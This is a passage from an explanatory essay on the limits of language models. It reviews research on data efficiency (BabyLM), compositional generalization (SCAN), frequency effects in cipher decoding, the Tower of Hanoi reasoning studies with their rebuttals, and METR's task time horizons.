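Yang and colleagues compare their own two models in the smaller track with the eight models from other publishers that had the highest overall scores. These ten scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, compared with an estimated 88.6% for people. But models in this track train on 10 million words, about what an infant hears in its first year, and one-year-olds barely speak. In the larger track in 2025, some models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, even though the scaling law predicts a high loss for so little text. This suggests that much of grammar needs far less data than general prediction does.

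However, BLiMP may be too easy. Kodner and colleagues found that in two thirds of its questions on subject-verb agreement, the verb directly follows its subject. In the rest, another noun comes between them, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", but the verb still agrees with the leftmost noun. A model that only matched the verb to the leftmost noun would get all of these questions right. Lampinen's examples raised the same worry about the nested sentences. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a small model has learned hierarchical grammar or used the shortcut.

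Outside grammar, the gaps are larger. On questions about everyday physical actions, the ten entries scored between 36% and 41%, where guessing would give 37.5%. On tracking objects, they scored between 17% and 29%, where guessing among the five answers in the 2025 version would give 20%. On language tasks for which they were trained further, the 2025 models fell short of both people and the 70-billion-weight Llama. In a study that won an award from Charpentier and colleagues, Raha Askari and colleagues tested whether models notice when a speaker breaks the conventions of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

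The models also lack the ability that Lampinen relied on, learning from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues tried using prompts instead of further training and found that the small models couldn't reliably use them. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for this kind of learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A child hearing 10 million words a year would need at least 250 years to hear that many.

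Bazin and colleagues doubt that even a good score would show much about children. Only about 10% of the 2024 winner's training words came from speech addressed to children, and the 2025 winner on language tasks in the smaller track used none. In the studies they reviewed, replacing other text with realistic speech to children sometimes improved results and sometimes worsened them. Children evidently learn from such speech, so they may use it in a way that the models do not. Several winning models also learn to fill in missing words using the words on both sides, whereas a listener has to understand a sentence before hearing the next one.

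### What should count as data

All these comparisons count words, but Buckner argues that people receive many more training examples than a word count suggests. Someone who looks at a mug while walking past sees it from a series of angles, and each view could count as a separate example. The brain also seems to replay experiences during sleep and rest, so it may learn from one event several times. BabyLM's organisers used a similar argument to justify allowing unlimited repetition of the training text in the challenge's early rounds. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers offered no evidence that memory works like another pass through a corpus.

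If sight and action count as data, adding them to a small model's training should help, but so far it hasn't. Gul and colleagues report that no entry trained on images and text beat the organisers' baselines, and no entry that learned from a teacher's feedback beat the models in the larger text track. These were weak tests, because few teams took part and captioned photographs are a poor substitute for moving about and handling things. But blind children learn to speak fluently, so sight can't explain how children learn grammar from hearing so few words.

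Whether evolution counts as training is harder to settle. On one view, a newborn resembles a model that has finished pre-training, so a child's learning should be compared with what a large model learns from a few examples in its prompt. By that standard, models look much more efficient. But the human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, while Chinchilla's corpus would fill several thousand. Evolution therefore can't have passed on anything like a corpus, though it could have passed on a better way of learning, which critics say the models lack.

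Sutskever took this side of the argument in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that models generalize dramatically worse than people and calling this a fundamental problem. He accepted that evolution might explain human skill in seeing and moving, which our ancestors needed for millions of years. But he argued that it doesn't explain mathematics and programming well, because these are too recent, yet people learn them from far fewer examples than models do. He also said that teenagers learn to drive after about ten hours of practice. Buckner's argument partly answers the driving example, since a teenager has already spent years watching traffic and moving around obstacles. It is less convincing for programming, because people have no obvious comparable stock of uncounted examples to draw on.

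### A difference or a ceiling?

The word ratio is strong evidence of a difference between children and language models. Even if every word a child hears counted a hundred times, Chinchilla's training data would still be about a hundred times larger. But the amount of data a learner needs doesn't determine how much it can eventually learn, and large models have passed grammar tests that critics thought were out of reach.

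Poor data efficiency becomes a ceiling when there is no more text to train on, either because public text is exhausted or because little was ever written on a subject. A model can't train on 10 billion words of a language that has only 10 million in writing, and text is also scarce for a rare disease or a new profession. In such cases, a person could succeed where a model trained in the usual way fails, and more computing power would help only if it could replace the missing examples. This is a ceiling in the sense of exhausted inputs, and a more data-efficient method would raise it.

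BabyLM could provide better evidence of how fast methods are improving if organisers ran every earlier winner on each year's new tests, as they did with GPT-BERT in 2025. If the best score at 100 million words then stayed flat for years despite many serious entries, while the same models kept improving with more text, it would be reasonable to conclude that known methods can't learn enough from a child's data. That would not show a limit on what they could learn from trillions of words. If a model without built-in grammar learned from 40 million words of ordinary speech and matched four-year-olds on tests that can't be passed using shortcuts, that would refute the claim that a child's data is too poor for such a learner.

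## New combinations and rare content: the SCAN commands and the cipher tests

Children may need less text than language models because they get more out of each example. Someone who learns the verb "to dax" can understand "dax twice" and "sing and dax" without having heard either phrase. A learner that only strengthened associations would have to see many such phrases before it could understand new ones. It should therefore make more mistakes as tasks get further from its training data, even if they get no harder.

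Researchers have tested this prediction in two ways. Some train small networks on simple commands and hold back certain combinations of words. Others give large language models coded messages to decode, and vary how common the code and the message are on the internet.

### The systematicity argument

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave the best-known argument behind the prediction. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a property of thought they called systematicity. They explained it by supposing that thoughts have parts, as sentences have words, and that the mind applies rules to the way the parts are arranged. A mind that can represent John, Mary and loving, and has a rule for combining them, can think both thoughts. Associations don't guarantee this, because someone could build a network that represents one of the thoughts but not the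 other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be systematic, but they argued that it would then only be the hardware running a system of symbols and rules. Their argument is about explanation, so no test score can refute it directly. Many later critics have made a bolder claim that experiments can test, which is that networks trained on examples will not become systematic at all.

*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed. It involves two speakers of a language whose ten names and ten predicates make 100 sentences. One speaker knows the 20 meanings and a rule for combining them, while the other has memorized 100 separate facts. Nothing they say within the language would reveal the difference. But if both learn a new name from a single sentence, only the speaker with the rule will understand the other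 nine sentences that contain the name. This ability to handle new combinations of separately learned parts is called compositional generalization.

### The SCAN commands

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned this idea into a test for neural networks called SCAN. A network reads a command in simplified English and has to write out the actions it stands for. For example, "jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times over:

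RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP

SCAN has 13 words and 6 actions, but its grammar produces 20,910 commands. Every command has exactly one correct output. Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of recurrent networks and varied which commands they held back for the test. The table shows the score of the best network on each test.

| Commands in the training set | Commands in the test | Best score |
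|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| All that need up to 22 actions | Those that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

The random test shows that networks can generalize well from few examples. One network trained on 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right. But almost every command in a random test set closely resembles one in the training set.

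The "jump" test is close to Evans's. The network had seen "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", and had learned "jump" on its own, yet it could not carry out "jump twice". It did much better with "turn left" because the action LTURN also appears in the output of other commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP appeared only as the output of "jump". Lake and Baroni compared the network's internal states for different commands, on a scale where 1 means that two states point in the same direction. The nearest neighbour of "run" was "look", with a similarity of 0.73, while the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had not learned to represent "jump" as the same kind of command as "run", so what it had learned about "run" did not carry over.

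Lake and Baroni conceded that the test might be too unclear for a network, which had little evidence that "jump" behaves like the other verbs. So they added some combinations with "jump" to the training set. With 8 added, the network scored 38.3% on the remaining combinations, and the score rose to 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner that had discovered the rule should have gone from failing to succeeding almost at once, so the gradual improvement looks like associative learning.

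Longer commands could have been hard just because a network that makes occasional errors has more chances to make one in a long sequence. Lake and Baroni reran the test with the correct length supplied, so that the network could not stop too early. The best network then got 95.8% of the 24-action commands right, which corresponds to about 99.8% accuracy per action. At that rate, it should have got about 92% of the 48-action commands right. It got 22.8%, so accumulated errors explain little of the failure.

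The same weakness appeared in translation. A network that had seen "I am daxy" a thousand times, with the French "je suis daxiste", was tested on eight simple variations, such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy". It translated only one correctly. When "tired", a word it had seen in 80 different constructions, replaced "daxy", it translated all eight correctly.

João Loula, Baroni and Lake addressed the worry about "jump" in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) by testing new combinations of words that the networks already knew well, such as "around" and "right". The networks still failed. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones but made mistakes that followed no pattern, so they had probably not mastered any of the rules. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues criticised the test itself in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018). They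 reversed the task, so that a network had to find the command for a given series of actions. Models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed version, so a high score on SCAN is weak evidence of a general ability to combine words.

### How later systems passed

In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google ran the test of longer commands on code-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model trained on text and code. When the prompt contained ordinary examples of step-by-step reasoning, the model got 16% right, slightly less than the best recurrent network of 2017. The team then prompted the model to split each command into shorter ones and translate these in order, reusing its earlier answers. With 14 examples in the prompts, the score rose to at least 99%. SCAN had been online for years, so the model may have seen some of the answers in training, but that cannot explain the difference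 between two prompts given to the same model.

In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Lake and Baroni changed the training instead. They trained a small transformer on a long series of episodes, each with its own assignment of meanings to words. "Jump" might stand for JUMP in one episode and WALK in the next. In each episode, the network saw a few commands with their outputs and had to work out the outputs for new commands. Memorizing what "jump" meant didn't help, so the network could succeed only by learning how to pick up a word's meaning from examples and combine it with others. Researchers call such training meta-learning, or learning to learn.

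After this training, the network made mistakes on fewer than 1% of the new-verb commands. In a related test with invented words, people were right roughly 80% of the time, and the network did about as well and made some of the same kinds of mistakes. But it still failed on longer commands.

### Does changed training refute the claim or concede it?

The 2023 network was an ordinary transformer that learned by small adjustments to its weights and had no built-in symbols or rules. Its success refutes the claim that such networks cannot learn to use new verbs systematically. It also supports what Lake and Baroni wrote in 2017, when they blamed the standard models of the time and named learning to learn as a possible remedy.

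A critic can reply that the training data already covered the kind of generalization being tested. The researchers knew which kind they wanted and gave the network thousands of episodes that rewarded it, so the test episodes were of a familiar type. In the same way, the network that Marcus trained only on even numbers would have succeeded if its training set had included a few odd ones. The failure on longer commands supports this reply, because the episodes gave the network no practice in producing outputs longer than those it had seen.

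Systematic behaviour does not always need specially designed training, which weakens this reply. Russin and colleagues argue that the pre-training of a large language model can itself be seen as a kind of meta-learning. That is plausible, since many texts introduce a new name or term and then keep using it, so a model that picks up its meaning quickly will predict the rest of the text better. Nobody had trained code-davinci-002 on episodes built for SCAN, yet it could apply a procedure shown in 14 examples to thousands of commands. The critic can still say that people wrote the procedure into the prompt, but the model supplied the ability to follow it, which the networks of 2017 lacked.

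None of this answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's original question of why systematicity is guaranteed. A network that becomes systematic with the right training might not have done so with different training. But people got only about 80% right on the test with invented words, so human thought may not be guaranteed to be systematic either.

### Codes with common and rare versions

Networks tested on SCAN are trained only on SCAN, but large language models are trained on so much text that researchers can hardly tell which combinations are new to them. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) got around this problem by comparing tasks that are equally hard but differ in how often they appear online.

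A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Moving every letter back by the same number decodes the message. The procedure is the same for all 25 shifts, but some appear more often in text. People use rot-13 on internet forums to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, and explanations of ciphers usually use a shift of 1 or Julius Caesar's shift of 3. In a large sample of web text, rot-13 was about 60 times as common as rot-2. A system that had learned the general procedure should do equally well with both.

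McCoy and colleagues also expected the content of the message to matter. A language model learns which texts are probable, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows how this could interfere with decoding:

P(answer | code) ∝ P(code | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded letters, and the second measures how likely the answer is as a piece of text. If the model applied the cipher perfectly, only one answer would fit, and the second factor would make no difference. If its decoding is even slightly uncertain, a likely answer can beat the correct one. Suppose a message ends in "bjy", which is "owl" in rot-13, but the sentence would more naturally end in "own" ("bja"). The model assigns "bjy" 95 times as high a probability when the word is "owl" as when it is "own", but it assigns "own" 1,000 times the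 probability of "owl" in that sentence. It will then favour "own" by more than ten to one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave somewhat as if they did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

GPT-4 received each message with the size of the shift and an example of the cipher. It decoded 82% of ordinary sentences from a news site with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on the three common shifts and less than 3% on all the others. When given a sentence with a shift of 12 about something not exactly planned from the beginning, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

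The researchers kept the shift at 13 and varied the sentences to be decoded. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became the less likely "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and then a jumble of the same words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the jumbled ones.

The pattern was similar on other tasks. GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly, but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which comes up about 150 times less often in web text. Reversing an order might be harder in itself, so the researchers also tested sorting numbers. Ascending and descending order come up about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending. However, GPT-4 did better with cipher shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, even though 13 was by far the most common in the sample. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's own training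 data may have contained a different mix of texts.

### Why a predicted pattern counts for more

A list of a language model's mistakes is weak evidence of a ceiling, because every system makes some mistakes, the collector decides which to include, and the next model may correct them. McCoy and colleagues instead predicted a pattern of mistakes from what the models were trained to do. They compared their approach to biology. Some birds bury thousands of seeds and have to find them months later, so one would expect them to remember places well, and they do. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise presents the cipher result as a prediction that follows from analysing the training task.

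The prediction could easily have failed. If GPT-4 had decoded all 25 shifts equally well, or jumbled sentences as well as ordinary ones, the results would have counted against the theory. The theory also leads to tests that people would be unlikely to think of otherwise. A typical rot-13 benchmark would contain ordinary sentences, so a model could score well on it and still be unreliable with unusual ones.

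However, McCoy and colleagues claim only that certain tasks are harder than others for language models, and explicitly deny saying that models can't do them. They therefore thought it fair to ask for the answer directly, without step-by-step reasoning. When they let GPT-4 reason step by step, it decoded much better, but it still did best on the common shifts and the likely sentences. The journal version by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and found similar effects.

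### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was a good test of the theory because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the same tasks. It did about as well on rare versions as on common ones, including ciphers with the rare shift of 12 and the common shift of 13. The gap returned only when the researchers made the tasks harder. With less likely sentences, o1 again did better on the common shift, and when all the words in a list began with "i", it was clearly better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. Even where the scores were equal, it sometimes used far more tokens on the rare version.

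The likelihood of the answer still mattered a great deal:

| Decoding rot-13 | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely answers | 51% | 92% |
| Least likely answers | 13% | 47% |
| Difference | 38 points | 45 points |
| Ratio of the odds of success | 7 | 13 |

The odds of success are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so o1's odds are 92/8, or 11.5, for the most likely answers and 47/53, or about 0.9, for the least likely. With about 100 sentences in each group, the rise in the ratio between these odds from 7 to 13 could be due to chance. But there is no sign that the effect shrank between the two models, although o1 was much better on both kinds of sentence.

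Tests of later models have mostly used likely answers. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, had 18 models decode single seven-letter words, 25 for each of the 25 shifts. With a simple instruction to reason step by step, the scores were as follows:

| Model | Words decoded |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 30.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | 44.2% |
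| GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 98.4% |

These totals put an upper limit on how much the frequency of the shift could affect accuracy. At high effort, o3-mini missed only 10 of the 625 words. Even if all 10 had rare shifts, it decoded at least 98% of the words with rare shifts, so the gap between common and rare shifts is less than two points. GPT-4o must have decoded at least 77% of the words with rare shifts. Comparing these results with GPT-4's 3% exaggerates the progress, because GPT-4 had to decode whole sentences without reasoning first. A model that gets 80% of single words right would get only about 13% of nine-word sentences completely right.

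Part of the difficulty with rare shifts also came from the instructions. Chen and colleagues had each model write its own instructions for the task after seeing three coded words without the answers. The largest Llama model's score rose from 44% to 61%, and across models the gains were greatest for the less common shifts. Another kind of prompt cut o3-mini's score at high effort from 98.4% to 24.6%, mainly because its answers were in the wrong format. Someone who tried only that prompt might have concluded that o3-mini could not decode ciphers.

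Single words that aren't in any dictionary show the bias toward likely text more clearly. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) includes an example in which GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, one of the common shifts. The right answer is "rakibo zlmqwe", but GPT-4o gave "ranker zlmqwe". It correctly decoded the second word, which doesn't resemble English, but turned the first, which does slightly, into an English word. One example proves little, but McCoy and colleagues predicted this kind of mistake.

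Nobody seems to have published the full comparison, with common and rare shifts and likely and unlikely answers, for a leading model of 2026. In an informal trial that April, the programming website Invent with Python (2026) sent several chatbots a rot-13 message without naming the cipher, and chatbots from OpenAI and DeepSeek understood it. But the message used the most common shift and was in ordinary English, so the trial did not test rare content. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes a more direct way to measure a model's preferences, which is to show it random letters and ask which shift produced them. Random letters fit all shifts equally well, so any shift the model keeps choosing reveals a bias. However, the paper applies this method to small versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, and the method measures a preference for certain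 shifts, not the ability to decode them.

### People also prefer the familiar

Defenders can reply that people do worse on unfamiliar content too. Many people take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues cite this finding and think people would probably also read "owl" as "own" in a decoded message. They expect the effect to be much weaker in people than in language models, because people can apply the same procedure to any shift, but they did not test this on people.

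Comparing GPT-4 with people would need as much care here as it did with nested sentences. GPT-4 usually had to answer immediately, whereas most people would decode a message letter by letter with pencil and paper. A fair human equivalent would be decoding a sentence in one's head while saying the answer aloud, which hardly anyone could do with a shift of 12. People with pencil and paper should be compared with reasoning models. Even with pencil and paper, people would probably make a few more mistakes on jumbled sentences than on ordinary ones, but a drop from 92% to 47% would be surprising.

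### What a shrinking effect would show

Defenders can also argue that the trend across models matters more than the existence of a frequency effect. If every new model does better with rare content, developers are gradually reducing the sensitivity to frequency. This is a fair answer to someone who infers a ceiling from GPT-4's results, because a ceiling would require scores on rare content to stop rising, and the score on the least likely sentences rose from 13% for GPT-4 to 47% for o1.

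But a shrinking effect does not prove that models have stopped relying on associations. By the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the strength of a single association after n experiences is

V = λ[1 − (1 − αβ)ⁿ]

If αβ is 0.01 and a corpus contains 100 examples of rot-2 and 6,000 of rot-13, the association for rot-2 reaches 63% of its maximum and the one for rot-13 practically 100%. A corpus ten times as large contains 1,000 examples of rot-2, which is enough to bring its association to practically 100% too. The gap closes without any change in how the system learns. A language model is far more complicated than this formula, but more data could hide its dependence on frequency in the same way.

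Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a task, because a larger corpus will not contain examples of it. McCoy and colleagues invented Boar Etruscan, a version of the children's code Pig Latin that adds "-uv" instead of "-ay" to the end of words. GPT-4 translated 39% of sentences correctly into Pig Latin and 13% into Boar Etruscan. Because their paper is now online, a future test would need a different ending.

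The accuracy gap between likely and unlikely answers, measured in percentage points, can also shrink while a model's preference for likely text stays the same. In the owl example, suppose that a better model reads the coded letters so reliably that they favour "owl" by 100,000 to one. "Own" is still 1,000 times as likely as a piece of text, so the model chooses "owl" by 100 to one. Its accuracy on unlikely answers is about 99%, and the gap has almost vanished, although the preference for likely text is as strong as before. This nearly solves the problem for users but makes the preference harder to detect for anyone studying how the model works.

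Critics would therefore have a good case if accuracy on invented tasks and unlikely answers stayed flat over several generations of larger models while accuracy on familiar ones rose. If both scores rose but the ratio of the odds stayed constant, that would suggest that training on a corpus leaves a lasting bias, but it would not be a ceiling. Defenders would have a good case if the ratio fell towards 1 on tasks hard enough that the models still made mistakes on both kinds of content, and if the models needed no more tokens for the rare kind. The models would have to work without tools, since a few lines of Python can decode any shift cipher correctly, however unlikely the message.

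## Success on longer tasks: the Tower of Hanoi and METR's time horizons

One wrong letter spoils a decoded message, and most useful work takes many more steps than decoding a cipher. Lake and Baroni's small networks failed on long SCAN commands far more often than accumulated errors could explain. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that much larger reasoning models also failed once a puzzle passed a certain length. METR, by contrast, has found that models succeed at longer and longer software tasks.

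### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues used four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The prompt explained the rules, and a simulator checked every move.

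The team chose puzzles partly because it suspected that questions from mathematics tests had appeared in the models' training data. Models scored lower on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people scored higher. For the puzzles, the team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. It also tested o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. Claude and the DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

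On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds of model scored zero on the largest ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks. Claude almost always solved the 5-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11.

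Two further findings suggested that length alone did not explain the collapse. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the point of collapse, even though most had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle, they still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

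### How a small error rate produces a cliff

A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, and can't correct a mistake, its chance of a perfect solution is

P(n) = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
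| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. If a model is equally accurate on every move, this roughly squares its chance of solving the puzzle. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at one size will succeed about 81% of the time with one more disk, and then 66%, 43%, 18% and 3% as further disks are added. On a chart of success against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden limit, even though the model's accuracy per move hasn't changed.

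Some of Apple's results fit this account well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the 8-disk puzzles, and its accuracy collapsed at 9 disks. Squaring 18% gives a success rate of about 3% for 9 disks, so two dozen attempts would often produce no successes.

Other results don't fit a constant error rate per move. Claude's near-perfect score with 5 disks suggests an accuracy of about 99.9% per move, and at that rate only 4% of attempts would contain a mistake in the first 40 moves. But with 8 disks, the first mistake typically came at around move 40. Claude also made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks and fewer than 50 with 12. Its error rate must have been higher on the larger puzzles almost from the start. A constant error rate can produce a sharp drop in success without a sudden limit, but it doesn't fully explain this drop.

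*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) suggests that a model may spend fewer tokens when a solution seems out of reach, which would explain the shorter reasoning and perhaps early mistakes.

### The objections and Apple's replies

In the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, published on 10 June 2025, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. (Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) Writing down a move takes about 10 tokens, so a 12-disk solution needs about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000, which is more than the models were allowed. Someone else had repeated the test, and a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

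This explains failures with 13 disks or more, but an 8-disk solution needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that models misjudge how much they can write. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped all puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointed to the early mistakes. Those mistakes are a strong reply, because a model that merely stopped writing would leave a list of moves that was incomplete but correct.

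Lawsen's second objection was right. With a boat for three people, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, so the models got zero on puzzles that nobody could solve. The impossible problems in SWE-bench Verified had the same kind of fault. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases too, but the models had mostly failed from three pairs on, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, the failure resembles GPT-4's trouble with rare ciphers more than a limit on how long a task the models can do.

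Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Shojaee and colleagues answered that they wanted to know whether models can carry out the steps themselves, just as a teacher may ask students to integrate by hand while knowing that software can do it. The program is also a standard exercise that models have probably seen many times, so they may be writing it largely from memory. Still, their success shows that they can produce the method and that their difficulty lies in applying it for hundreds of moves. Many people would have the same difficulty without pencil and paper, and Apple's study gives no human scores.

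If the models had already learned the algorithm, it is less surprising that putting it in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues therefore tried the same thing with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no benefit. But the algorithm they supplied tries one legal move after another and backs out of dead ends. The model still has to do the whole search, so this was a poor test of whether a model can follow given steps.

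They also tested whether randomness caused the collapse. Language models normally pick each token partly by chance. When the team made R1 choose the most probable token every time, it still collapsed at 8 disks. This rules out unlucky token choices as the main cause, but not compounding errors, because a model can still make mistakes without randomness, and one mistake is enough to spoil a solution.

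### A million moves without a mistake

Five months later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reported a perfect solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A person making one move per second without a break would need about 12 days. Their system, MAKER, used gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model that doesn't reason before it answers.

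MAKER prompts the model for one move at a time. Each prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The system repeats each prompt until one answer has three more votes than any other, then uses the new position in the next prompt. It discards answers that are very long or in the wrong format, because these are more often incorrect.

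If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one likely wrong answer, a lead of k votes produces the right move with probability

pᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ]

At 99.9% accuracy per answer, a system that always took the first answer would have almost no chance of completing a million moves without an error. Requiring an answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. These figures assume that errors in repeated answers are independent. In a trial, Meyerson and colleagues asked the model twice about each of 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and it got none of them wrong both times. But a few steps in the full run were much harder, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

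In these tests, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew. o3-mini had collapsed in Apple's experiment, but here it had the lowest error rate of the commercial models compared, so the individual moves were evidently not too hard for it. The trouble must have come from producing a long solution in one go, in which a model has to keep track of the position and build on its own earlier mistakes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely in models that did not reason, while a reasoning version of Qwen3 stayed fairly stable over 100 turns.

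MAKER's reliability comes mostly from its procedure. People supplied the strategy and divided up the task, while ordinary software tracked the position and counted the votes. The model only had to apply a rule to make one move at a time. A short program could do that too, and hardly anyone had doubted that a language model could. The model still needs some competence, because voting helps only when the right answer is more common than any wrong one, so a system that picked legal moves at random would soon fail.

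MAKER refutes the claim that a model's errors must eventually derail any long task. Computers and communication networks also achieve reliability by correcting the errors of unreliable parts, and this isn't considered a flaw in them. The result doesn't show that a model can solve the puzzle unaided, which was Apple's question, and the ARC puzzles raise the same dispute over what a harness may contribute. It is also unclear how many tasks this method could handle. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution from insight and tested only execution, since someone had already worked out the strategy and every step had a single right answer.

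### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, the nonprofit that examined Anthropic's internal data, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. This isn't how long the model itself works, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR's chart of time horizons has become so prominent that investors and researchers search it for signs of a slowdown.

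METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark the answers. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then gets six attempts at each task, with a harness that lets it use tools. For each model, METR fits the curve

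log[P/(1 − P)] = a − b·log₂ t

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, a reflects the model's ability and b shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. It attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. In METR's tasks, a model can run a program and repair it if it fails, whereas one illegal move spoiled the answer in Apple's test.

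METR also excludes tasks that are long only because they repeat something short. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks. The moves in a Tower of Hanoi depend on one another, but each is so simple that MAKER could treat it almost as a separate task. By this standard, solving a 20-disk puzzle shows little about the kind of long work METR cares about.

### From 50% to 80%

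Requiring success 80% of the time shortens the horizons a great deal:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, old task suite | 55 min | 20 min | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, old task suite | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, new task suite | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 0.19 |

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple standard of comparison in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose that a model has the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of success then halves at regular intervals, as radioactive material decays:

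P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. This is the Tower of Hanoi formula with minutes in place of moves. Success reaches 80% at t = h·log₂(1/0.8), which is 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes close to this. For Opus 4.5, a constant error rate predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times what METR measured.

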